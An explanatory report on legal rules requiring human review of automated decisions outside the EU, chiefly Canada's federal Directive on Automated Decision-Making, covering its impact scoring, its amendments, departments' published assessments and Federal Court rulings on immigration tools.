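# Human review requirements for automated decisions outside the European Union

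## What a human review requirement asks for

A human review requirement is a binding rule that a person must take part in a decision that software makes or shapes, or be available to reconsider it. Governments have written such rules for decisions about welfare benefits, loans, jobs, housing and insurance, where software now does much of the sorting that clerks and loan officers used to do. Outside the European Union, the rules include a 2019 Canadian directive, data protection laws in Brazil, China and South Korea, and a 2026 Colorado statute. Some apply only to government bodies, while others cover private companies. They also differ on when a person must be involved and what that person must be able to do.

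In this report, the deployer is the organisation, such as a benefits agency or a bank, that uses an automated system to make decisions about people. An adverse outcome is a refusal, termination, reduction or materially worse offer for the person concerned.

### Software that decides and software that advises

An automated decision is an outcome for a particular person that a computer system produces from data. For example, a person applies for a loan online, a statistical model estimates how likely she is to repay, and the bank's system compares that estimate with a cut-off and emails her a refusal. Nobody at the bank has read the application. This decision is solely automated, meaning that no person plays a real part in it before it takes effect.

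Much software only scores an application, ranks it against others or recommends an answer, and an official then decides. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), lists roles for AI that range from decision support to sorting and classifying cases. Its guidance page *What is ADM* uses an insurance example to distinguish the score from the decision. Calculating a customer's risk score is profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Setting the premium based on that score, without meaningful human involvement, is an automated decision.

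Deployers do not always know whether their decisions are solely automated. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many employers who automate recruitment were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Many had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The two are easy to confuse because both can use the same model, score and cut-off. They differ in what the employee does between seeing the score and sending the answer, and an organisation may keep no record of that.

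### Four forms of mandate

Writers often use *human oversight*, *human involvement* and *human in the loop* interchangeably. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) criticises European legal writing in particular for equating a person's presence in the decision process with oversight. It is safer to sort the rules by when the person acts and who starts the review than to rely on these terms.

A human final decision rule requires a person, not the system, to make the decision before it takes effect. Canada's Directive, for example, requires this for federal systems at the top two of its four impact levels. Such a rule applies even if the applicant does not ask for a human decision or know that software was involved.

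Under review on request, the system may make the decision, but the affected person can then have a human review it. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) gives an example: an insurer whose software has shaped a customer's contract runs a telephone line on which she can ask an employee to reconsider. This costs the deployer little because most people never call. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects that it relies on people whom the decision has already harmed to request a review, and many of them lack the means or knowledge to do so. Even if they do ask, a remedy can be slow, and the harm continues in the meantime.

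A right to refuse lets an individual reject a decision because it was solely automated. If a bank's software turns down a loan application, for example, the applicant could tell the bank that she does not accept a decision made that way. Chinese and South Korean law both contain such rights. On its face, a right to refuse is stronger than a right to review, because the individual objects to how the deployer reached the result and need not show that the result was wrong. Its practical effect depends largely on what the deployer must do after a refusal.

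An opt-out lets a person choose, before the decision, to have her case assessed without the automated system. A July 2024 draft of California's privacy rules, which the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reproduces in its *Report Supplement* (2024), barred a business from starting to process a consumer's information with the technology once she had opted out. An opt-out is of little use unless people learn in time that a system will assess them, so it usually needs to come with a notice.

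One law can combine several of these forms. Many legislatures copied or departed from Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Green lists Kenya, Mauritius and South Africa among the countries that prohibit such decisions by default, much as the GDPR does, whereas Brazil's law and a Quebec bill of 2020 allowed them and gave protections to the people affected.

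### Five questions to put to any rule

The name of a human review requirement indicates little about its strength. An unenforced rule that a human must make the final decision may help an applicant less than a modest right of review backed by a regulator. Five questions show how these requirements differ.

1. What triggers the rule? The trigger may be the subject of the decision (credit, say, or public benefits), the seriousness of its effect, the kind of organisation that makes it, or the share of the work that software does. Most rules combine several of these.
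2. What must the person know and see? A reviewer may need training in the system and its known errors. She may have the whole application in front of her, or only a score and a coloured flag.
3. Can that person change the result? Authority on paper is one part of this. Time, workload and the reaction of a supervisor to a reversal are the others.
4. What exceptions apply? Common ones cover consent, contracts and decisions that another law authorises. Some governments also let an official excuse an agency from the requirement.
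5. Who enforces it? The answer may be a data protection authority, an attorney general, a court, or nobody outside the agency that runs the system.

The third question is harder than it looks, because a reviewer with full authority may still follow the machine. Psychologists call this automation bias, where people defer to an automated system and scrutinise a case less than they would without it. Green collects the evidence, much of it from policing and the courts. London police officers who checked the matches of a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges sometimes depart from the scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date, but often to detain people whose scores favoured release. Several studies also found judges harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

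In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a model scores reports of child neglect, researchers found that staff were able to override many of the model's errors. Green nonetheless concludes that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that an agency should have to show that its form of review works before it adopts the system. That conclusion may be too strong for decisions such as loans and benefits, where a reviewer can often check for a wrong income figure or a missing document and does not have to predict outcomes better than a model. Still, a rule that only gives reviewers the power to override achieves just part of what its drafters wanted.

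### The nominal human

Nearly all of these laws share a drafting problem with the first question, the trigger. If a rule applies only when a decision is solely automated, a deployer can avoid it by adding a person who approves whatever the system proposes. Applicants then lose the rule's protection, even though the model and its refusals haven't changed.

Of the 41 policy documents that Green surveyed, 20 restricted or regulated "solely" automated decisions. He argues that under the letter of such laws, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid them. This matters even when deployers act in good faith. In criminal justice and child welfare, the public-sector uses of algorithms that have caused the most protest, an official usually made the final decision, so a rule about solely automated decisions did not apply. *The European Union general data protection regulation* similarly notes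 that much automated decision-making supplements human judgment and so appears to escape the prohibition in Article 22.

Drafters and regulators usually say that human involvement must be *meaningful*, and that a decision without it still counts as solely automated. European data protection authorities adopted this position early. Under their guidelines, as IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* summarises them, a company remains subject to Article 22 if its employees merely rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles, and the overseer needs "authority and competence to change the decision". The UK test, in ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, also depends on whether human involvement was meaningful.

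Requiring human involvement to be "meaningful" leaves open what counts as meaningful. Green found seven documents that insisted on meaningful human input, none of which defined it precisely. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) shows why the test is hard to apply to a realistic system. A deployer might send the cases its model is uncertain about to an employee who decides them unaided, and let the confident predictions through with a quick approval. The uncertain cases may well have had meaningful involvement and the confident ones may not, although the same process handled both. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove much either, since an employee who nearly always agrees with the model may be rubber-stamping, or the model may nearly always be right. In May 2026 the UK regulator cited evidence, in ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.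 Colorado's 2026 law defines the review in an attempt to remove the vagueness.

Another approach is to consider how much weight the score carries, rather than what the employee does. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), did this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only sent information to lenders, who made the actual decisions. However, the German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases where the score is insufficient. Based on that finding, the CJEU held that producing the score was itself the automated decision. The judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had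 decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it generally did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

The reasoning is attractive because it depends on how often a bad score leads to a refusal, which an outsider can in principle measure. How widely it applies is less certain. The case concerned a score that one company supplied to another, and the judges did not have to decide what follows when a bank runs its own model and an employee approves the output. Courts outside the EU are free to ignore the judgment.

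Legislators can also drop the word "solely" and cover assisted decisions. That closes the gap but makes the scope very wide. Colorado's first AI Act, passed in 2024 and later repealed, applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision. The definition, which the Future of Privacy Forum reprints, included any content, prediction or recommendation from an AI system that served as a basis for the decision. If a caseworker relied on an AI-written summary of a long file, the Act would probably have covered her agency, even if she then spent an hour on the case. Rules this wide impose duties on the use of many ordinary office tools, which gives businesses a reason to oppose them. A Virginia bill of the same year was narrower. It covered only systems specifically intended to decide autonomously or to be a "controlling factor", a phrase it did not define.

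Some bills use one test for notice and a narrower one for human review. AB 2930, a California bill of 2024 that did not become law, required a deployer to notify people whenever an automated tool was a substantial factor in a decision, but let them ask for an alternative process only where the decision rested *solely* on the tool's output. The compromise is sensible on cost, since a notice is cheaper than a second process. But a deployer could avoid offering the alternative process, from which the applicant has most to gain, by adding a nominal human reviewer.

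### One refused application

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A person applies for something she needs, and a model gives her application a score that does not meet the threshold for approval. An employee sees the score and confirms the refusal in under a minute, and the applicant receives a rejection letter.

In version A, the deployer is a government agency and the application is for a benefit. In version B, the deployer is a bank and the application is for a loan. The type of deployer matters because several of the mandates bind only public bodies, while others are consumer or data protection laws that cover the bank but may not cover the agency. Each version also has a variant in which no employee is involved and the system sends the refusal itself.

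Laws differ in how they treat the employee's one-minute review. Under a law that covers only solely automated decisions and sets no standard for the quality of human involvement, her click takes the refusal outside the law, leaving the applicant with less protection than if no employee had been involved. Under a law that requires meaningful involvement, the short review is evidence against the deployer, though perhaps not conclusive evidence, because some applications lack a required document and anyone can see that in ten seconds. A law that also covers assisted decisions applies with or without the employee, so the remaining question is what the deployer owes the applicant.

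The case deliberately leaves open whether the employee could have approved the application on her own authority, whether her screen showed the application itself or only the score, what training she had, and how often she had disagreed with the model. The lawfulness of the refusal depends on these facts under some mandates but not under others. The applicant, who has only the letter, cannot know them.

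## Canada's 2019 Directive and the human final decision

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets binding rules for how Canada's federal departments may use software in decisions about people. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that manages government spending and administration, and the Secretariat is the department that supports it. The Directive is not a statute, since Parliament did not pass it, but it binds departments because the Treasury Board has authority over them. In slides for a public consultation, the Secretariat described such directives as setting "mandatory requirements" for federal organisations.

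The Directive took effect on 1 April 2019 and gave departments a year to comply. It applies to systems they developed or bought after 1 April 2020, which it sorts into four impact levels. The software may decide alone at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

### Departments and systems in scope

The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It does not apply to the Canada Revenue Agency, because the agency's own statute excludes it. This is a large gap, since the agency pays family benefits as well as collecting tax. The Directive also does not cover provincial governments, including their welfare offices, or private companies such as banks.

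Within a covered department, the Directive applies to software that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning a decision under legal powers that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests. This includes decisions about benefit claims, permits, entry to Canada and federal hiring, as well as decisions to investigate someone's conduct. The system has to be in use, though a pilot that affects a few real clients is enough. If a department built a system before April 2020, the Directive applies once the department improves the system's analytical abilities or uses it on a different group of clients, but not if it only does routine retraining.

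The Directive covers software only if it also replaces or assists human judgment. A check that only applies a clear age limit from a regulation is out of scope, so it can refuse people without an impact assessment or a human decision. This makes sense when the rule is mechanical, but a wrong date of birth in the department's records would still produce a wrong refusal, and the Directive would not help the person refused.

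The Directive covers systems that only assist a decision, so a department cannot avoid it by adding an employee who approves whatever the system proposes. It applies to systems that give an officer a score, a recommendation or even a summary of the client's information, including when the officer makes the final decision. The department must still complete the assessment, notify clients and explain refusals. The Directive is about as broad as Colorado's repealed 2024 Act, but it is easier to comply with because its duties are light at the lowest level and increase at higher levels.

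National security systems are exempt, although the Secretariat urges departments to follow as much of the Directive as they safely can. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask the federal government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board for an exception. The department must give its reasons, and two of its senior officials must approve the request first.

### How a department scores a system

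A department finds a system's impact level by filling in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a version with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, or the steps taken to manage that risk. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the wording of many questions. Officials state, for example, whether a decision's effects are reversible, and whether they will be brief, last for months or years, or be perpetual. They also rate the possible effect on a client's economic interests on a four-step scale from "little to no" to "very high".

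The calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the points for the risk answers. The total, out of a possible 169, is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the points for the mitigation answers, out of a possible 77.
3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, take 15% off the raw impact score. In whole points, this means a mitigation score of 62 or more. Below that, the raw score stands.
4. Express the result as a percentage of 169. A system is at Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV from 76%.

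Suppose a department builds a model that scores applications for a benefit. The last column uses invented points, and the rest of the table comes from the Secretariat's scoring rules.

| Part of the questionnaire | Questions | Maximum points | Example system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 33 |
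| Data | 16 | 55 | 31 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 98 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 7 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 | 54 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 61 |

The mitigation score is 61 out of 77, or 79.2%, which is just too low for the deduction. The raw score therefore remains 98 out of 169, or 58.0%, so the system is at Level III and a person must make every final decision.

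If the department earns one more mitigation point, its mitigation score rises to 62, or 80.5%, and the deduction applies. The impact score becomes 98 × 0.85 = 83.3, which is 49.3% of 169. The system drops to Level II, where the software may refuse applicants by itself, even though the model, the benefit and the applicants haven't changed.

Different answers to a few risk questions can change the system's level. If officials decide that the effects of a refusal would last years instead of months and would be difficult to reverse, the raw score might rise by four points to 102. After the deduction, the score would be 86.7, or 51.3%, which would return the system to Level III.

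As in the example, the mitigation threshold alone determines whether a system with a raw score from 87 to 99 is at Level II or Level III. Some measures that earn mitigation points protect applicants. An audit trail, for instance, makes it easier to find out later why the system refused someone. Others, such as consulting more groups or completing a privacy assessment, have little to do with whether a person should look at the file. Yet all of them count towards removing the human final decision, which is a questionable trade.

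Uncertainty can also lower the level, because the Secretariat instructs officials who do not know the answer to a question to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, but for risk questions it means that an unknown risk counts as a small one.

The department answers the questions about its own system at the start of design and again before the system goes into use. It must publish the final results on the government's open data portal and review them on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Publication at least lets outsiders see the answers and dispute them.

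### What each level requires

Appendix C of the Directive sets duties for each level. The duties below are from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the 2025 amendments. The amended Directive numbers some clauses differently, so some of the wording may differ too.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
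|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; people check its quality and can override it | Same as Level I | People review the system's output, and a person makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Notice before the decision | Plain-language notice | Same as Level I | Notice that also directs clients to the published explanation | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General description of the system online | Also individual reasons for a refusal | Same as Level II | Same as Level II |
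| Peer review | None | At least one qualified expert | Same as Level II | At least two qualified experts |
| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Training | Basic, by role | Same as Level I | Technical and recurring | Same as Level III |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

The duty to explain is probably the most useful of these to a refused applicant. From Level II upwards, the department must tell her the main factors behind the system's output, how the system weighted or scored them, and how officers used the output. She needs this to judge whether to challenge the decision. At Level I, the department only has to publish a general description of how the system works.

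Peer review lets someone other than the system's owners question the system, and perhaps its impact level, because under the draft the experts also examine the impact assessment. The department must publish the review or a summary before using the system. The reviewers need not be very independent, though, since at Levels II and III the department can use a single expert from another federal institution or a vendor it pays.

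Approval moves up the hierarchy with the impact level. An assistant deputy minister, the senior official responsible for the programme, can approve a system at Level I or II. The deputy head, who runs the department, must approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a Level IV system. A department that would rather not take a project to ministers therefore has a reason to keep the project's impact score low.

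At Level IV, the 2023 text required a means of verifying that staff had completed their training courses. The draft extended some training to every level and made technical training recurring at Level III and above, but it did not require this verification.

At every level, departments must also tell clients how they can challenge a decision. The draft added that these options must be timely, effective and easy to access. It did not create a new appeal or require a person to hear the challenge, so an applicant's options depend on the law governing the particular benefit.

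### What the officer must do before deciding

The wording of the human involvement rule changed little between 2019 and 2025. For Levels I and II, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2023 text had one sentence, "Decisions may be rendered without direct human involvement." For Levels III and IV, it required "specific human intervention points" during the process and added, "The final decision must be made by a human."

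That last sentence requires a human to make the final decision, but an officer could comply with it without reading anything. A department could put an intervention point at the very end of the process, where the officer clicks to confirm the system's answer, and the human involvement rule doesn't specify what she must do there.

The Secretariat's 2024 draft kept the sentence on the final decision and replaced the intervention points with "clearly defined human involvement". Under the draft, people must review the system's decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness" and can override them. To check accuracy, an officer has to compare the output with something else, such as the applicant's documents. Checking appropriateness presumably lets her consider circumstances that the model did not take into account.

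The draft still leaves much to the department. It does not require the officer to open the application or spend any minimum time on it. It also does not require her to form a view before she sees the score, though doing so might reduce automation bias. It gives her the power to override the score but does not protect her from a manager who dislikes overrides.

The record that departments must keep has a similar weakness. Under the draft, they document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and use the findings to correct problems. But an officer who agrees with the system need not record what she checked. The duty to explain refusals helps somewhat, because the department has to tell the client how its officers used the output, and it would be awkward to claim that an officer had reviewed the case if she had only seen a number.

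Another difficulty arises when software settles only one part of a case. Suppose software determines that an applicant's household income is too high, and an officer then refuses the benefit on that ground. The officer made the final decision, but the software resolved the only point in dispute. The old wording did little about this as long as the department had named its intervention points. The new wording calls for a review for accuracy, so the officer should check the income figure on which the refusal rests.

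The requirement for a human final decision covers approvals as well as refusals. Limiting it to refusals would cost less and concentrate officers' time on the people with most to lose, but a mistaken approval can also cause hardship if the department later demands its money back.

### What changed in 2023 and 2025

The Directive provides for its own regular review, and the two most recent reviews changed many of the requirements surrounding the human final decision. The third review led to seven changes, which took effect on 25 April 2023. Catherine Luelo, then the government's Chief Information Officer, listed them in a notice to departments, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023). The changes extended the Directive to internal matters such as hiring, performance management and security screening, so it now protected federal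 employees as well as the public. Departments also had to publish the impact assessment and the findings of the peer review before launching a system. Other changes strengthened bias testing, data governance and explanations, and added questions about effects on people with disabilities and the reasons for automating.

Luelo gave transparency, accountability and fairness as the aims, and did not list the officer's role. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, discussed the challenges and risks under nine headings, none of which was the officer's role. New systems had until October 2023 to meet the new requirements, and existing ones had until April 2024.

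The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) paid more attention than earlier reviews to whether departments were following the rules. Its first goal was to "increase and verify" compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat had not been checking compliance closely enough. The review proposed that, before a system goes into use, a senior official approve its impact assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the Directive. The Secretariat would then publish an annual summary of these reports. The review also proposed extending the Directive to bodies that the 2023 text had excluded, such as the Auditor General and the Privacy Commissioner.

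The proposals also aimed to protect clients better, especially people with disabilities, which was the reason given for documenting complaints and overrides. Departments would also have to test systems for accuracy and for possible infringements of human rights. The impact assessment, which had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in 2024, grew to its present length. Some proposals increased openness, but the Secretariat also wanted to drop the duty to release source code, arguing that no other federal software carried one.

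For human involvement, the stated purpose was to clarify that people still have a role in quality assurance and overrides when the system makes the decision. In the consultation slides, but not the full draft, people at Levels I and II would also be "notified when the system produces undesirable outputs". Without that alert, an employee who can override a wrong refusal may never learn that it happened.

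The Chief Information Officer's office within the Secretariat oversees compliance with the Directive. The 2023 text let the Treasury Board respond to a breach with any measure allowed by the Financial Administration Act, the main statute on federal financial management. The draft removed that clause as a duplicate of one in a broader policy. Neither version gives an outside regulator a role in enforcement or lets an applicant file a complaint under the Directive itself.

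### The refused benefit application

The Directive applies to version A of the test case, the benefit refused after a one-minute check, if the agency is a covered federal department and the system dates from after April 2020. The employee's involvement doesn't change this. The Directive doesn't cover version B, the bank loan.

At Level II, the refusal complies with the rule on human involvement whether or not the employee takes part in the decision. The agency must tell the applicant beforehand that it uses an automated system. When it refuses her application, it must explain the main factors behind her score and what the employee did with the score, and tell her about any way to challenge the result. Someone at the agency must be able to override the system, but the Directive gives her no right to have that person review her case.

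At Level III, the agency clearly breaches the directive if the system sends the refusal itself. The employee's confirmation satisfies, at least on its face, the requirement that a human make the final decision. The newer wording also requires her to have reviewed the output for accuracy and appropriateness. If her screen showed only the score, she could not have done so, and the agency would have broken the rule. If the screen showed the application, even so short a review might have been enough in a straightforward case.

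Even a clear breach of the Directive would not by itself give the applicant her benefit or a fresh decision. The Directive provides for consequences only between the Treasury Board and the agency, so she would have to use whatever appeal the benefit programme offers or go to court. As in the worked example, whether she was owed a human decision at all could have depended on a single mitigation point.

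## How Canada's Directive has worked in practice

Federal departments had published 22 Algorithmic Impact Assessments by August 2024, more than five years after the Directive took effect, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. This appears to be the latest full count. Departments had released at least five more by March 2026, for a total of about 27 if they withdrew or replaced none of the earlier ones. The federal AI register, which opened in November 2025, lists 409 systems.

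### Published assessments and their levels

There were very few assessments at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited a newspaper report that there had been only one, from the Treasury Board itself. The Treasury Board replied that institutions are responsible for publishing their own results and that more would follow. Bitar and colleagues, who wrote the third review, later counted five. They attributed the low count partly to the Directive's April 2020 cut-off and to the pandemic, which had diverted departments' resources. They also thought many institutions might not know about the Directive, even though it is binding. The count had reached 18 when The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* appeared in 2024.

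At least eight departments and agencies have now published an assessment. The table gives examples, mostly from the Government of Canada's Open Government Portal.

| Department or agency | Examples of systems assessed, with release dates |
|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) | Visitor visas (January 2022); study permit extensions (November 2025) |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | Proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app (October 2021) |
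| Veterans Affairs Canada | Mental health benefit (December 2022); disability benefits (January 2024) |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Knockri hiring pilot (February 2024) |
| Public Services and Procurement Canada | Assistant for the backlog of pay cases (April 2024) |
| Transport Canada | Air cargo targeting (by August 2024) |
| Canada Border Services Agency | Remote Reporting, a smartphone app with facial recognition (November 2024) |
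| Employment and Social Development Canada | Inspections of employers of temporary foreign workers (June 2025) |

IRCC, the immigration department, accounts for at least 11 assessments. Its *CIMM* (2023), a written answer to a member of Parliament, lists the seven it had published by then, all at Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a Level I employment insurance system that helps officers work through a backlog of recalculations by putting the most important cases first.

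It is unclear how many systems have reached Level III or IV. These eight assessments with known levels make up less than a third of those published, so some of the others may be at Level III or IV. But the department with the most assessments had none at those levels in 2023, which suggests that the rule requiring a human to make the final decision applies to very few systems.

### The AI register and the gap

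The federal register of AI uses opened on 28 November 2025 with entries from 42 institutions, according to Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). The register leaves out AI inside low-risk commercial products such as spell checkers. Officials compiled it from existing sources, including impact assessments, access to information requests and answers to Parliament. The Government of Canada calls it an early version for gathering feedback.

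Comparing 409 systems with about 27 assessments exaggerates the gap, because the final assessment is due only at launch. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 44% of the registered systems were still in development and 39% were in production. The better comparison is with the roughly 160 systems in production.

Some registered systems are also outside the Directive, such as the Canada Revenue Agency's software for detecting fraudulent transactions. Other tools transcribe audio or search documents and may never affect a decision about anyone. An assessment can cover a system that uses no AI, because the Directive also applies to automation that follows rules written by people. Three of the seven systems on IRCC's 2023 list used no AI.

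The gap is therefore a reason for outsiders to ask about particular entries, but not proof that departments have skipped hundreds of assessments. Employment and Social Development Canada has a system that highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire foreign workers. The border agency has one that identifies areas of concern in security screening. Both seem to assist decisions about people or businesses, and could need an assessment if they are in use and recent enough.

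The register does not show whether anyone reviews the systems' decisions, because its entries do not link to assessments or state whether a person oversees each system and at what stage. Law professor Scassa suggests adding both in *Canada's proposed AI Register*. The missing information about oversight matters more here than the total number of entries.

Das and colleagues also found that 86% of the systems are for internal use. This seems to describe who operates the software rather than whom it affects, since an officer's tool for assessing visa applications also has internal users. Few entries explain how employees learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*, the Government of Canada promised a register with information on quality assurance, accountability and bias. Officials marked the first milestone complete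 in December 2025, after publishing a version without fields for this information. The Secretariat planned to improve the register after a public consultation, which closed in March 2026.

### The visitor visa system

IRCC's system for visitor visa applications from outside Canada is at Level II, where the Directive lets software refuse applications by itself. But IRCC (2022) announced that only an officer can refuse an application and that the system never recommends a refusal.

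The software first sorts applications by complexity. If an application is routine, the software can approve eligibility, meaning that the applicant meets the conditions for a visit. An officer then checks admissibility, meaning whether something such as a criminal record bars the applicant from Canada, and makes the final decision. The officer can reassess eligibility if new information casts doubt on it. If the software does not approve eligibility, an officer assesses that as well.

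According to the published assessment, which Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined in *Is This Not Enough?*, officers do not see the rules the software applied or the results of its analysis. This is a sensible protection against automation bias, because officers cannot defer to a score they have not seen. It may be incomplete, though, because an officer who receives an application without an automatic approval can presumably tell that the software did not treat it as routine.

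Keeping the analysis from officers would also be a problem at Level III, where they must check the system's output and so need to see it. A department has to choose whether officers judge the application independently, check the system's output, or make their own judgment before checking the output. The Directive does not specify which approach is preferable.

Outside scrutiny of this system focused on the model and paid little attention to how officers decide the applications that reach them. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the system in 2018, before the Directive existed, and IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) acknowledges that the review does not cover everything the Directive requires. The reviewers praised the transparency of the decision tree, which classifies cases through a series of simple tests. They also suggested trying more complex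 models, but IRCC kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

IRCC's assessment rates the system as having "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms, partly because the software only makes positive decisions. That rating is reasonable with regard to refusals, but applicants the software does not approve may have to wait longer and face closer scrutiny. The assessment gives little detail on which features of an application lead to this.

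Das and colleagues collected posts from five Reddit forums on immigration to Canada to see how applicants understood the process. Many people were trying to work out from brief refusal letters what they had done wrong. One said an officer had refused a friend a transit visa, partly for insufficient funds, although the friend had C$1,500 for a four-hour layover in Canada. Reddit users are not a representative sample, and the posts cannot show whether software affected any particular refusal. But the posts suggest that publishing an impact assessment has not helped these applicants much.

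Elsewhere, IRCC lets software approve some applications without an officer. The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes that do this, one for emergency travel from Ukraine and one for electronic travel authorisations. IRCC assessed the Ukrainian programme at Level II. It has no assessment for the travel authorisation system because it built that system before assessments were required.

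### The Federal Court and Chinook

The leading court cases concern another IRCC tool, Chinook. It is based on Microsoft Excel, and officers have used it since 2018 to view application information in a simplified form. IRCC maintains that Chinook is not AI and does not make or recommend decisions. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* likewise suggests treating it as decision support. Immigration lawyers worry that officers may rely on the condensed version without reading the whole application, and then refuse it with standard text.

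A refused applicant can ask the Federal Court for judicial review, in which a judge examines whether the decision was fair and reasonable but does not normally reweigh the evidence. In *Majid Haghshenas and The Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an Iranian entrepreneur who had planned to open a business installing lifts and escalators in Canada challenged the refusal of a work permit. He argued that Chinook had produced the decision.

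Justice Henry Brown rejected the argument. He wrote that, on the evidence, "the Decision was made by a Visa Officer and not by software". Despite IRCC's position that Chinook is not AI, he accepted that artificial intelligence had assembled some of the input, but he did not think this affected the outcome. The court had to determine whether the decision was reasonable, and treating the use of AI as decisive would "elevate process over substance". He also did not consider the use of AI relevant to the duty of procedural fairness.

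The judge therefore asked who had made the decision and whether the officer's reasons were sound. His analysis of Chinook did not depend on how long the officer had spent or what her screen had displayed. That was less of a problem here than it might be in other cases, because the officer's notes were specific. She questioned the engineer's proposed salary and pointed out that the business plan had no estimate for warehouse space, so someone had evidently engaged with the plan. A refusal written in standard phrases would better test whether reviewing the reasons is enough to reveal that a human reviewed the case in name only.

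Later applicants have had little more success. In *Raja*, *Ardestani* and *Jamali*, all from 2023, the court held that using Chinook is not in itself presumptively problematic. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* describes a later ruling that relied on these three cases and *Haghshenas*. In that case, a woman and her family had received nearly identical refusals, which she attributed to Chinook. The judge found this speculative and said that she needed "clear evidence". The family had submitted the same supporting documents, which explained the similarity.

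Such evidence is hard for an applicant to obtain. CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* recounts that in *Ocran* (2022), IRCC had not kept the Chinook spreadsheets, and they were not in the official record before the court. The judge dismissed the case on other grounds and left open whether their absence made the record deficient. *Mehrara* (2024) concerned how much applicants are entitled to know about the use of such technology, and Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises the answer as "not much at all".

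Judges also presume that an officer has reviewed all the evidence unless the applicant shows otherwise. This made sense when officers had little choice but to open the file. The presumption is less reliable when a tool lets an officer decide from a summary, and IRCC holds any records that would show whether the officer opened the file. The court could still focus on reasonableness while requiring IRCC to preserve those records.

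### Who can act on a breach

Within a department, the programme's assistant deputy minister is responsible for complying with the Directive, and the deputy head is accountable for the responsible use of automated systems. The Treasury Board's Framework for the Management of Compliance lists possible consequences for non-compliance by severity. According to Bitar and colleagues, these start with training or closer collaboration and, in serious cases, can include financial penalties for individuals and limits on an institution's authority.

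There is no record of any sanction under the Directive, although there is little evidence from after 2023. Bitar and colleagues wrote that the Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action over the Directive. In its 2023 answer to Parliament, IRCC reported that neither the department nor any of its employees had been found in breach. It added that it had received a perfect score on the questions about the Directive in the latest Management Accountability Framework report, an internal government assessment of departments' management.

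A clean record could mean that departments comply, or that few people check. The second explanation fits better with the fourth review's aim of verifying compliance. IRCC's score is some evidence in the department's favour, but the public cannot tell from an internal score whether officers examine applications properly.

An applicant can ask a court to set aside a refusal, a remedy the Treasury Board's compliance framework does not offer. But in judicial review the court considers the individual decision, so a judge who followed *Haghshenas* would probably not overturn an otherwise reasonable refusal just because the department had failed to publish an assessment.

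### Critics and the 2026 deadline

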